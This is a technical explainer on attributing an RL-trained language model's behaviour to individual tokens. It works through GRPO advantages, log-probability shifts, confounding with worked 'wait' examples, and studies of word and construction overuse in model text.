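# Attributing a language model's behaviour to individual tokens: probability shifts, advantages and causal tests

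## Tokens, probabilities, advantages and three causal questions

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and changes to score higher. Some tokens then appear far more often than before, and token attribution is the attempt to find and explain them. Researchers mostly find these tokens with two methods that take little compute. They compare each token's probability before and after training, or they check which tokens occur in answers with high scores. Either method can show that a token and a high score occur together, but showing that the token contributed to the score requires further assumptions or an experiment.

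### From prefix to rollout

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and the model has written "The answer is". The prompt and these words make up the prefix. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "102", 4% for "112", 1% for "about", and tiny shares for everything else. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and repeats the process until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The complete sampled answer, including any written reasoning, is a rollout. Two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, and a single early draw can change much of what follows because every later probability depends on the tokens before it.

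Reinforcement learning describes this in terms taken from robotics and games. The policy is the rule for choosing actions; here it is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prefix and the action as the next token. An action's only effect is to add that token to the prefix. The reward, a number for how good the answer was, comes once, at the end, and can cover a great many choices. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing up the reward, gives about 23,000 tokens as the average length of a rollout by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a set of competition mathematics problems.

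The probability of a whole rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small to compute with. Researchers therefore add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token with a probability of 2% has a log-probability of −3.91, and a token with a probability of 20% has a log-probability of −1.61.

### What training changes

The reward comes from a grader, which may be a simple program or another model. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes the basic scheme, in which the grader scores every candidate response and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its probabilities) to make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used a rule that gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not.

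In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert reduces the weight adjustment to the direction of weight change that would make a given token more likely after its prefix, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. If the number is positive, the update pushes the token's probability up, and if it is negative, down. For attribution, training methods differ almost entirely in how they calculate that number.

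To see what training did, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. The simplest comparison is the log-probability shift. The Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, define it for a token and a prefix as:

log-probability shift = ln P(token | prefix, trained model) − ln P(token | prefix, base model)

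RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker supplies the reward. If a token's probability after the same prefix rises from 2% to 20%, its shift is ln 0.20 − ln 0.02 = ln 10, or about 2.3. A fall from 20% to 2% gives −2.3. The sign shows which of the two models gives the token a higher probability. A divergence lacks this information because it measures only how far apart the two models' whole next-token distributions are at one position.

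The shift measures a ratio, so a token that goes from 0.002% to 0.02% also shifts by 2.3, although hardly any reader would notice the change, while a token that goes from 50% to 90% shifts by only 0.59. The shift is also specific to one prefix. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to take text that the trained model produced and compute both models' distributions from the identical prefix at every position. A word's count per answer can rise even when its shift at each prefix is zero, because answers are longer or because the trained model more often reaches places where the base model would have used the word too. For example, DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden increase in the word "wait" while training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, but the answers also grew much longer over the same training run.

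### One number for the whole rollout

A widely used way of computing the "how good" number is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for one prompt (64 in their experiments, 16 for DeepSeek-R1) and grades each of them. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

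Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ = (1/G) Σ Rⱼ and σ = √[(1/G) Σ (Rⱼ − μ)²]

Here G is the number of rollouts in the group, Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and Aᵢ is its rollout advantage.

Four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have a mean reward of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Dividing by G − 1 instead of G inside the square root, as many statistics packages do by default, would give ±0.87.) Every token of the first rollout receives +1, including the decisive step of the calculation, the commas, the word "so", and any wrong turn that the model later corrected. If the rewards were 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success would receive +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one.

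The full method limits how much a single update can gain from moving a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference model. The reference model can differ from the base model. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so a policy can stay close to its reference while its log-probabilities shift far from the base model's.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what the formula amounts to when rewards are only ever 0 or 1. Leaving the two brakes aside, the update for a prompt equals

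σ × (average direction that favours the correct rollouts − average direction that favours the incorrect ones).

If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, σ is zero and the group provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates. One variant, DAPO, discards such groups. Another, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by σ, which would change the advantages in the example from ±1 to ±0.5.

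For attribution, the part in brackets matters more. It contrasts the correct rollouts with the incorrect ones. Suppose the word "neatly" occurs in both correct rollouts of the example and in neither of the incorrect ones. The update pushes its probability up twice, whether or not the word helped. Such coincidences tend to cancel over many groups, but not within a single group.

### A number for each token

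The older alternative is to train a value function, usually a second language model, to predict the expected reward from any prefix. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the chance that the answer will be right. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the expected reward before it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that GRPO simplified, uses such estimates, so each token gets its own advantage.

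Suppose the chance of success is 60% at the start and stays there until the model writes a wrong digit, which lowers it to 20%. The digit has a token advantage of −0.4. Later the model writes "wait", which raises the chance to 50% and so has an advantage of +0.3. The remaining tokens raise it from 50% to 100%, and the answer is right. The token advantages sum to −0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the final reward of 1 minus the starting expectation of 0.6. This holds for any rollout, because the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Before dividing by σ, GRPO computes an estimate of the same total, since the group's mean reward approximates the expectation at the prompt. But GRPO assigns the whole total to every token, whereas a value function would split it among them. The wrong digit therefore gets the same reinforcement as the correction.

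People use GRPO mainly because good value functions are hard to get. Shao and colleagues point to the memory and compute needed for a second model of comparable size, and to the difficulty of learning a value for each token when only the last one carries a score. Manvi and colleagues add that the value function has to infer both what counts as a right answer and how the policy is likely to continue. According to DeepSeek-AI, long reasoning adds to the difficulty because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so the final reward is hard to predict from a partial answer. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison on a mathematics benchmark, PPO at a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO and came close to it only after careful tuning. Manvi and colleagues try to improve the value function by showing it other rollouts for the same prompt with their rewards, but never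 the outcome of the rollout it is scoring.

An estimated token advantage is a model's prediction and may be wrong. Even an exact advantage is a causal contrast only in a particular sense, which the next section explains.

### Three questions about one token

When people ask what a token "did", they may be asking any of three things.

The generation question is whether the token changes what the model writes next, and thereby whether the answer is right. The scoring question is whether the token's presence changes the grade of an otherwise identical answer. The training question is why training made the token more frequent.

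The answers to the three questions can differ widely, as an example from outside computing shows. A trainee at a call centre has taken to saying "absolutely". Saying it makes him more likely to skip looking up the customer's account, so he gives wrong information more often. His supervisor scores recordings for friendliness and does not check facts. Cutting only the word from a recording would leave the score the same. He says it more than he used to because the supervisor praised his best calls as a whole. Those were mostly calls with cheerful customers, with whom he often says "absolutely", and he carried over the manner of those calls, including the word.

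For language models, the design of the grader sometimes answers the scoring question without an experiment. The accuracy reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics depended only on the final answer, so an extra "wait" in the reasoning could not change the reward if the answer stayed the same. This doesn't show whether "wait" helped the model reach right answers, or why it became common. At a later stage, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. One Chinese word in a hundred-word English passage lowers this reward by 0.01, whatever its effect on the mathematics. When the grader is a neural network, there is no such explicit rule, so the scoring question needs an experiment. The training question of why a word became common needs evidence about the training run itself, such as the evidence OpenAI gathered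 when it traced its models' frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward.

### Association, confounding and intervention

Two things are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other. If rollouts that contain "wait" are right 70% of the time and rollouts without it 50% of the time, "wait" and correctness are associated. This could be because writing "wait" leads the model to catch mistakes. It could also be because rollouts that set out the working in full are right more often and have more places where "wait" might occur. Full working would then be a confounder, which is something that affects both whether the token appears and how the answer scores.

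Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, not just exaggerate its size. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine that aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but that doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk. In the records, people who take aspirin die one and a half times as often as those who do not. A doctor who took this difference to be the effect of aspirin would withhold a drug that saves lives.

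GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, which removes prompt difficulty as a confounder because each rollout is compared only with others for the same prompt. Pooling raw rewards across prompts reintroduces this confounder, so a word that the model uses mostly on easy problems will look like a cause of success. Differences between rollouts for the same prompt, such as length or an early choice of method, can still confound the comparison after the mean is subtracted.

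An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing while everything else stays the same. In Hernán and Robins' example, a person on a pavement wants to know whether looking up at the sky makes passers-by look up. The person tosses a coin for each passer-by and looks up only on heads. Since the coin is unrelated to who is walking past, a large difference in how often passers-by look up on heads and on tails must come from the person looking up. For tokens, the intervention depends on the question. To study generation, an experimenter keeps the prefix, changes the token and lets the model write the rest. To study scoring, the experimenter edits only the token in the finished answer and grades it again. To study training, the experimenter changes the reward or the update and runs training again. A result from one of these experiments does not carry over to the others, as the example of the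 trainee's "absolutely" shows.

The experimenter must also say what takes the token's place. Hernán and Robins argue that "the effect of aspirin" means nothing until one specifies a dose and an alternative, and the same is true of "the effect of 'wait'". *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests. One blanks out a token, leaves the rest of the reasoning in place and measures how far the model's probabilities for the final answer move. The other substitutes the model's second most probable token, lets the model write the remainder again and checks whether a right answer becomes wrong. A token could easily matter by one measure and not by the other. If the later text already repeats the token's content, blanking it out may change little, while an early substitution can still lead the model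 to a wrong answer. Zhang notes more generally that a different replacement, or a different way of continuing afterwards, defines a different quantity, and warns against merging predictive value and causal contribution into a single "credit".

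## Theory: when an advantage measures a token's effect

In the notation of reinforcement learning theory, the token advantage is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is a prefix and a is a possible next token. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the model writes a and then continues as it normally does. V(s), the expected reward at the prefix itself, equals the average of all the Q values, each weighted by its token's probability.

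Q alone is a poor guide to what a token contributes, because most of it may come from the prefix. Subtracting V removes the prefix's share. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two reasoning steps that follow different prefixes. One lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points and the other raises it by 20. The harmful step still has the higher Q because its prefix was more promising, so a search that keeps the steps with the highest Q would keep it and drop the helpful one.

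### The random draw as an experiment

In *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021), Pan, Gürtler and colleagues argue that Q − V is a causal effect, and *Skill or Luck?* (2024) repeats this reading. An effect has to be measured against an alternative, and a next token has thousands. Pan and colleagues therefore compare the token with the policy's average over all its choices, which represents what would normally have happened. The difference is Q − V by definition. Their more useful point is that ordinary samples are enough to estimate it, because there are no confounders when the state is fully observed.

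A language model computes the next token's probabilities from the prefix alone. Anything that makes "wait" more likely at that point, including the model's internal activations, is determined by the prefix, so it is the same in every rollout that has reached it. Only the random number that the software draws to pick the token differs between rollouts. The draw is like the coin toss in the example of the person on the pavement, except that the coin may be weighted 75 to 25. If many rollouts pass through one prefix, an analyst can group them by their next token, average the rewards in each group and treat the difference between the averages as the effect of choosing one token over another.

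The rollouts being compared must share the whole prefix. If they share only the last ten words before the token, the earlier text may differ, and it can affect both the next token and the reward. The token must also be sampled at random, because if the software always takes the most probable token, there are no rollouts with a different token to compare.

When an advantage measures a token's effect, it measures the total effect on the grade, both through the later text and directly. Unless the grader checks only the final answer, a positive advantage might mean that the token improved the answer or that the grader favours the word.

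The comparison with the policy's average has an odd consequence, because that average includes the token itself. If p is the token's probability, then

A(s, a) = (1 − p) × (Q of the token − average Q of the other tokens).

In the simplest example that Pan and colleagues give, there are two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0. The better action's advantage is 1 minus its probability, so if a policy takes it 99% of the time, its advantage is 0.01, although choosing the other action would still reduce the reward by 1. A small advantage can therefore mean that a token has little effect or that the model nearly always writes it. To compare two particular tokens, we can subtract one advantage from the other, which cancels V.

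### One prompt, 100 rollouts

Suppose a model answers one mathematics problem 100 times. In 60 rollouts it makes no error and never writes "wait". In the other 40 it makes an error, and for simplicity all 40 share the same prefix, up to and including that error. The model then writes "wait" in 30 of them and something else in 10.

| Rollouts | Number | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error, no "wait" | 60 | 54 | 90% |
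| Error, then "wait" | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Error, no "wait" | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% |

At the error prefix, random sampling determined which rollouts got "wait", so comparing the success rates with and without it is fair. "Wait" raises the chance of success by 20 points, from 20% to 40%. (This treats the counts as exact probabilities; with real samples of 30 and 10, the difference could easily be luck.) The value of the error prefix is 14 correct out of 40, or 0.35, so the token advantage of "wait" is 0.40 − 0.35 = +0.05. The formula above gives the same result, (1 − 0.75) × 0.20 = 0.05.

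Now suppose an analyst ignores the prefix and sorts all 100 rollouts by whether they contain "wait". Of the 30 rollouts with "wait", 12 succeed (40%). Of the 70 without it, 54 + 2 = 56 succeed (80%). Subtracting the prompt's mean reward of 0.68 gives an average rollout advantage of −0.28 with "wait" and +0.12 without it. In a table of tokens ranked by average advantage, "wait" would therefore appear near the bottom.

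An error raises the chance of "wait" from 0 to 75% and lowers the chance of success from 90% to 35%, so it confounds the association between "wait" and failure. Rollouts with "wait" succeed 40 percentage points less often than rollouts without it. "Wait" itself contributes +20 points to this gap, and the difference in errors contributes −60, since most rollouts without "wait" never went wrong. Subtracting the prompt's mean does not remove the confounding, because the error happens after the prompt.

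A developer who acted on the ranking by banning "wait" would cut the overall success rate from 68% to 62%, because all 40 rollouts with the error would then succeed at the 20% rate. If the model always wrote "wait" after the error, the overall success rate would rise to 70%.

Real data on such words have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 500 mathematics questions and found that self-reflection was more frequent than in its base model but did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. This could be because self-reflection is useless, or because it is useful but occurs mostly where the model is already likely to answer wrongly.

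### What the update does with the same numbers

GRPO's expected update makes "wait" more common, even though the 30 rollouts containing it have an average rollout advantage of −0.28.

A model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For now, we assume that every prefix has its own list of scores. If "wait" has probability p and the model draws it, the direction that makes this draw more likely raises the score of "wait" by 1 − p. If the model draws another token, the direction that makes that token more likely lowers the score of "wait" by p. With p = 0.75, these changes are +0.25 and −0.75.

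The update multiplies each amount by the rollout advantage. The expected push on the score of "wait", per rollout that reaches the error prefix, is then

0.75 × (0.40 − 0.68) × 0.25 + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.68) × (−0.75) = −0.0525 + 0.0900 = +0.0375.

The first term comes from the rollouts with "wait". They did worse than the prompt's average, so they lower the word's score. The second comes from the rollouts that continued without it. They did even worse, so the update makes their continuations less likely, which raises "wait" relative to the alternatives. There are only a third as many of these rollouts, but each changes the score by three times as much because its continuation was less likely. A ranking by average advantage omits the second term because it counts only the rollouts that contain the word.

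Training is thus right on average, while the attribution that an analyst reads off the same rewards is wrong. Both use the prompt's mean as the point of comparison, and 0.68 is the wrong one for an error prefix whose value is 0.35. In the update the mistake cancels. Replacing 0.68 with 0.35 gives

0.75 × 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.15) × (−0.75) = +0.0375,

and any other constant would give the same result. No such cancellation happens when one averages advantages over a token's occurrences.

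### Why a useless token gets no push on average

The general case takes only a little more algebra. Let p(b) be the probability of token b at prefix s, and let c be any number that does not depend on which token the model draws. The expected push on the score of token a is the sum, over every token b that the model might draw, of

p(b) × [Q(s, b) − c] × [1 if b is a, otherwise 0; minus p(a)].

The Q terms add up to p(a) × Q(s, a) − p(a) × V(s), since V is the weighted average of the Q values. The c terms add up to −c × [p(a) − p(a)], which is zero. What remains is

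expected push = p(a) × [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = p(a) × A(s, a).

Multiplying this by the probability of reaching s gives the expected push per rollout sampled from the prompt, which in the example is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.015. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove the formula for decision problems in general in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, and note that it was already known. If a token's expected reward equals the prefix's average, its advantage and expected push are both zero, however good or bad the rollouts that contain it are.

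The result concerns a token's score, but the token's probability also depends on the scores of its rivals, so a neutral token's probability can drift a little as the scores of helpful and harmful rivals change. Because of the factor p(a), a rare token's probability also rises slowly even when the token helps a lot. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised update without this factor. The update multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its estimated advantage times a step size, then rescales. After one small step, the shift in a token's log-probability is roughly proportional to its estimated advantage minus the average at that prefix. Under this update, a log-probability shift would come close to measuring a causal effect, though only for one step and one prefix.

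The formula also implies that GRPO's single number for the whole rollout averages out to the correct push for each token over many rollouts through the same prefix. The use of one number is often criticised, and *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls it a fundamental failure of credit assignment, which is right about a single rollout. Setlur and colleagues make the same point about averages by noting that rewarding a policy with its own step-by-step advantages, in addition to the final reward, produces the same update as the final reward alone.

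A separate number for each token does reduce noise. In the example, one rollout through the error prefix pushes the score of "wait" by between −0.24 and +0.51. The standard deviation is 0.26, seven times the expected push. The expected push would reach twice its standard error after about 195 rollouts through that prefix, or nearly 500 from the prompt. Subtracting the prefix's own value of 0.35 instead of the prompt's mean cuts the standard deviation to 0.19 and the number of rollouts needed by almost half. Li and colleagues describe the same problem for a token that contributes nothing, whose update averages zero but varies in size with the reward due to all the other tokens.

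Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, try to separate tokens that caused success from those that merely accompanied it. They mask stretches of the reasoning, measure how far the probability of the answer falls, and give a larger share of the update to the stretches that cause the largest falls. On grade-school word problems, this raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points across three small models, and reversing the weights lowered it. With three runs per condition, only one of the three gains in final accuracy was statistically significant. Their measure keeps the later text fixed, so it does not estimate Q − V.

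### Where the assumptions fail

The zero-push result assumes separate scores for every prefix, many samples, no clipping, and no division by length or by the standard deviation. Practical training violates most of these assumptions, and the violations have quite different consequences.

**Length.** As originally published, GRPO divides each rollout's update by the number of tokens in it. Liu and colleagues show that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones, since a long wrong answer spreads its penalty over more tokens. A useless word can profit from this. Suppose that "wait" did nothing in the example, so that rollouts through the error prefix succeeded 35% of the time with or without it, but that it doubled the length of the answer. Counting length in multiples of the shorter answers, the expected push becomes

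0.75 × (−0.33 / 2) × 0.25 + 0.25 × (−0.33) × (−0.75) = +0.031.

That is nearly as large as the push the helpful "wait" received. At a prefix with better prospects than the prompt's average, the sign would flip and the same word would become less likely. Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO also omits this division.

Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmful when rewards are only 0 or 1. It multiplies all the expected pushes for a prompt by the same positive factor, so a neutral token still gets none, but it changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt that the model solves 95% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.50 for one that it solves half the time, so the division scales up its advantages 2.3 times as much. For this reason alone, a token that helps on easy prompts and hurts equally on medium ones could become more common overall. With graded rewards, a token that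 changes the spread of the scores but not their average can also receive a push.

The group mean raises a similar concern because it includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the token drawn. By the formula Lambert gives for the leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the other rollouts' rewards, including the rollout's own reward only shrinks every advantage. In a group of eight, it multiplies each one by 7/8.

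Chen and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by coin flip. No token could influence the reward, so every token's expected advantage was zero. To a first approximation, the model's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability, should have stayed constant. Instead, it fell steadily when training used clipping and rose when it didn't. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far during that update, and it affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

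The rise without clipping is possible because real updates take finite steps, while the push formula gives only the direction of an infinitely small step. For a choice between two options, Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards lower the entropy on average if the likelier option has a probability below about 82% and raise it otherwise. Probabilities can therefore shift systematically in a run where no token affected reward, so a log-probability shift alone does not show that a token had an effect.

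**Samples and shared weights.** The hardest condition to meet is having many samples at one prefix. Rollouts from the same prompt soon diverge, so with 16 rollouts per group, nearly every prefix beyond the opening words occurs only once. Each token there gets a single noisy advantage, with no other samples to average out the noise. Training still works because a real model computes the scores for all prefixes from shared weights, so updates at similar prefixes add up. Sharing weights also means that updating one token's score can change another's, as *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) describes.

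### The effect depends on who continues the text

The 20 points that "wait" adds in the example depend on how this particular model continues the text. The word would add nothing if the model always repeated its mistake after writing "wait", or if it corrected the error just as often without writing "wait". Q averages over everything the policy might write next, so changing the policy changes Q, even at a prefix where the next token's probabilities stay the same.

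Setlur and colleagues use a separate policy, which they call a prover, to continue the text and measure the advantage of each step. A very strong prover solves the problem from almost any prefix, good or bad, so every step has an advantage near zero. A very weak prover fails from all of them, with the same result. One way to build a stronger prover is to sample K continuations from the original model and keep a correct one if there is one, which turns a success rate of q into 1 − (1 − q)^K. Applied to the error prefix, this gives:

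| Continuations sampled | Success with "wait" | Success without | Effect of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| 4 | 87% | 59% | 28 points |
| 16 | 99.97% | 97.2% | 2.8 points |

The word and the prefix are the same in every row. Setlur and colleagues found that provers with K above 1, but not too large, were the most useful for training, which fits this pattern. Anyone who says a token "matters" therefore needs to say which policy finished the answers.

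How sensitive the advantage is depends on whether different choices lead back to the same place. Pan and colleagues expect it to be fairly stable where paths rejoin, as when every route through a building passes one doorway, and they found it more stable than Q while training a policy on a simple video game. They expect trouble in "tree-like" environments, where each action leads to a separate branch. Text is a tree, because two different prefixes never become the same prefix. In practice, many branches may still be equivalent. Once a solution has stated the correct intermediate result, for example, the wording that led there probably makes little difference. Researchers can test whether this holds for a given token, because a language model can restart from any prefix, as Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) point out in *VinePPO*.

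For the training question, the relevant policy is the one that produced the rollouts for each update. An advantage measured with the finished model can differ from the one that drove the change. Early in training, a model might write "wait" and then just restate its working, so the word has no advantage. Later it might learn to recheck the calculation after "wait", which gives the word a positive advantage. By the end it might write "wait" after nearly every error, and the advantage would shrink towards zero because it compares the word with the policy's average over possible next tokens, which would now consist almost entirely of "wait".

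## Observation: which tokens a trained model over-uses

A model over-uses a word when it produces the word more often than expected. Researchers take the expected rate from the base model, from human writers or from paraphrases of the model's own text, and the same word can be over-used relative to one of these baselines but not another.

### Three baselines

The base model is the natural baseline for measuring what training changed. The simplest comparison is to count words in each model's output. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) collected 32 words that earlier research had found to be more common in model-written text than in human text. Almost all of them were also more common in the output of Llama Instruct, a model trained with human feedback, than in that of Llama Base. But word counts also depend on what each model writes about, whereas the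 log-probability shift compares the models after the same prefix. Neither comparison detects overuse that was already present in the base model. If the base model writes "delve" ten times as often as people do, and the trained model writes it just as often in the same places, the log-probability shift is zero.

Comparing with human text reveals such inherited habits, but human usage varies widely by genre. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted corrections of the form "not X, but Y" in texts by three Claude models and by human writers. The models used 33.5 per 10,000 words in oratory, where the humans used 14.9, but 1.3 in informal answers to questions, where the humans used 8.2. Pooling the genres would have combined the models' over-use in oratory with their under-use in informal answers.

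The evidence for both differences is weak. Each is based on about 20 short passages of model text, the human speeches are mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The detector's counts are also unreliable. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were genuine corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. The rest were mostly ordinary contrasts. If the English detector had the same shares of false hits, the rates of genuine corrections would be about 27 for the model and 2.5 for humans in oratory, and 1.1 and 1.4 in informal answers, so the model's under-use in informal answers would almost disappear.

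A model may use a word more than people do simply because it writes about different things. A paraphrase baseline controls for this by comparing the model's sentences with paraphrases of them. Because the meaning is held constant, the comparison shows whether the model tends to choose one wording where another was available.

### Why AI-generated text is hard to read

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (October 2026) used this baseline in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* to study text from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They collected 120 conversations on everyday topics, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays on school assignments. A translation model turned each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. If a construction became rarer after the round trip, they concluded that the model that wrote the text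 had preferred it to an available alternative.

They looked at constructions that psycholinguists have linked to reading difficulty. The table shows the general pattern for the frontier and near-frontier models, though individual models differ.

| Feature | Example | Original text compared with its paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs that never occur in a reference corpus | "reader-patience budget" | More |
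| Nouns used as verbs | "calendar it" | More |
| Lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one | "this asymmetry bites" | More |
| Object relative clauses without "that" or "which" | "the job you hate" | More |
| Object relative clauses with "that" or "which" | "the job that you hate" | Fewer |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | More in chat and coding, little difference in essays |
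| Long distances between grammatically linked words | "had" and "claims" in "had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims" | Longer in chat and coding, not in essays |

Most of these are constructions rather than single tokens, so a search for over-used tokens could easily miss them. For example, a model that drops "that" from the relative clause in "the job that you hate" writes "you" immediately after "job". A list of tokens that became more probable would contain "you", and nobody reading it would guess that the habit was leaving out "that".

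The main weakness of this design is the translator. Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so a rare word pair may disappear in the round trip whether a person or a model wrote it. The older models provide a partial check. Text from the two Llama models and the base version of Olmo, an open model, changed little on the word-pair measures, so the translator does not change every text greatly. But when a text has more rare word pairs, translation can also remove more of them. The paraphrase baseline therefore measures distance from plain, translated English, not from human prose.

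Clark and colleagues also compared the models with human text, using 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. All nine frontier and near-frontier models used inanimate subjects with such verbs more often than the students did, and they also used rare word sequences more often. This supports the result from the paraphrases, although professional writers would probably use rare word sequences more often than schoolchildren do.

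Within the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the version trained to reason. Newer models do not always show larger effects. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficulty-related features, and in eight of those 19 the 95% intervals did not overlap.

### Measuring change at a single position

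Word counts and paraphrases treat a text as a whole. To see where training changed the model's behaviour within a text, researchers compare the model's probabilities before and after training at each position. The log-probability shift, defined earlier, makes this comparison for one token, while divergence and entropy describe the whole list of next-token probabilities.

The usual starting point for a divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens v, it is

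KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v) / Q(v)].

This is the average log-probability difference when one draws tokens from P. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team avoided both problems with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

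It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no token in common.

Entropy describes a single distribution:

H(P) = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v).

It is 0 if the model is certain of the next token.

Suppose that only "wait" and "so" are possible at some position. The table shows the three measures for five possible effects of training.

| Probability of "wait", base → trained | Shift of "wait" | JS divergence | Entropy, base → trained |
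|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 20% | +2.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 → 0.50 |
| 50% → 90% | +0.59 | 0.10 | 0.69 → 0.33 |
| 90% → 50% | −0.59 | 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.69 |
| 10% → 90% | +2.20 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 50% → 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 → 0.69 |

The second and third rows have the same divergence, although training made "wait" more likely in one and less likely in the other, because divergence doesn't show the direction of a change. Entropy shows neither the direction nor the size of a change. In the fourth row, training reverses the model's preference but the entropy stays the same, and in the last row the entropy is high although training changed nothing.

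The shift has a sign but applies to only one token, so it can be small for the token in the text even when the probabilities of the alternatives change a lot. It also weighs changes differently from divergence. The first row has a much larger shift than the second but only half the divergence. A researcher would use the shift to find words that went from rare to noticeable, and the divergence to find places where the models would often write different things.

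Sampling settings can hide a change completely. The Qwen team generated text with a common restriction called top-p sampling, set to 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of 70%. They computed most divergences on those tokens alone. In the first row of the table, "so" exceeds 70% by itself in both models, which removes "wait" and makes the divergence exactly zero. This method is suitable for studying what the model would write under these settings, but it would hide the early growth of a verbal habit. The team repeated the measurement without the restriction and still found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions.

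### Whose text to use

Researchers must give both models the same prefix, because otherwise the 200th token of one answer might be in the middle of a calculation and the 200th token of the other in a conclusion. They also need to use the same software for both models. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* notes that the programs that generate rollouts and the programs that train the model can give slightly different log-probabilities for the same model, which would look like a small shift in probability.

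The average signed shift depends heavily on whether the text comes from the trained model, the base model or somewhere else. In the fourth row of the table, the probability of "wait" rises from 10% to 90%. In text that the trained model writes, "wait" follows this prefix 90% of the time with a shift of +2.20, and "so" follows 10% of the time with a shift of −2.20, so the average shift is +1.76. In text that the base model writes, the proportions are reversed and the average is −1.76. The divergence at this prefix is 0.37 in both cases.

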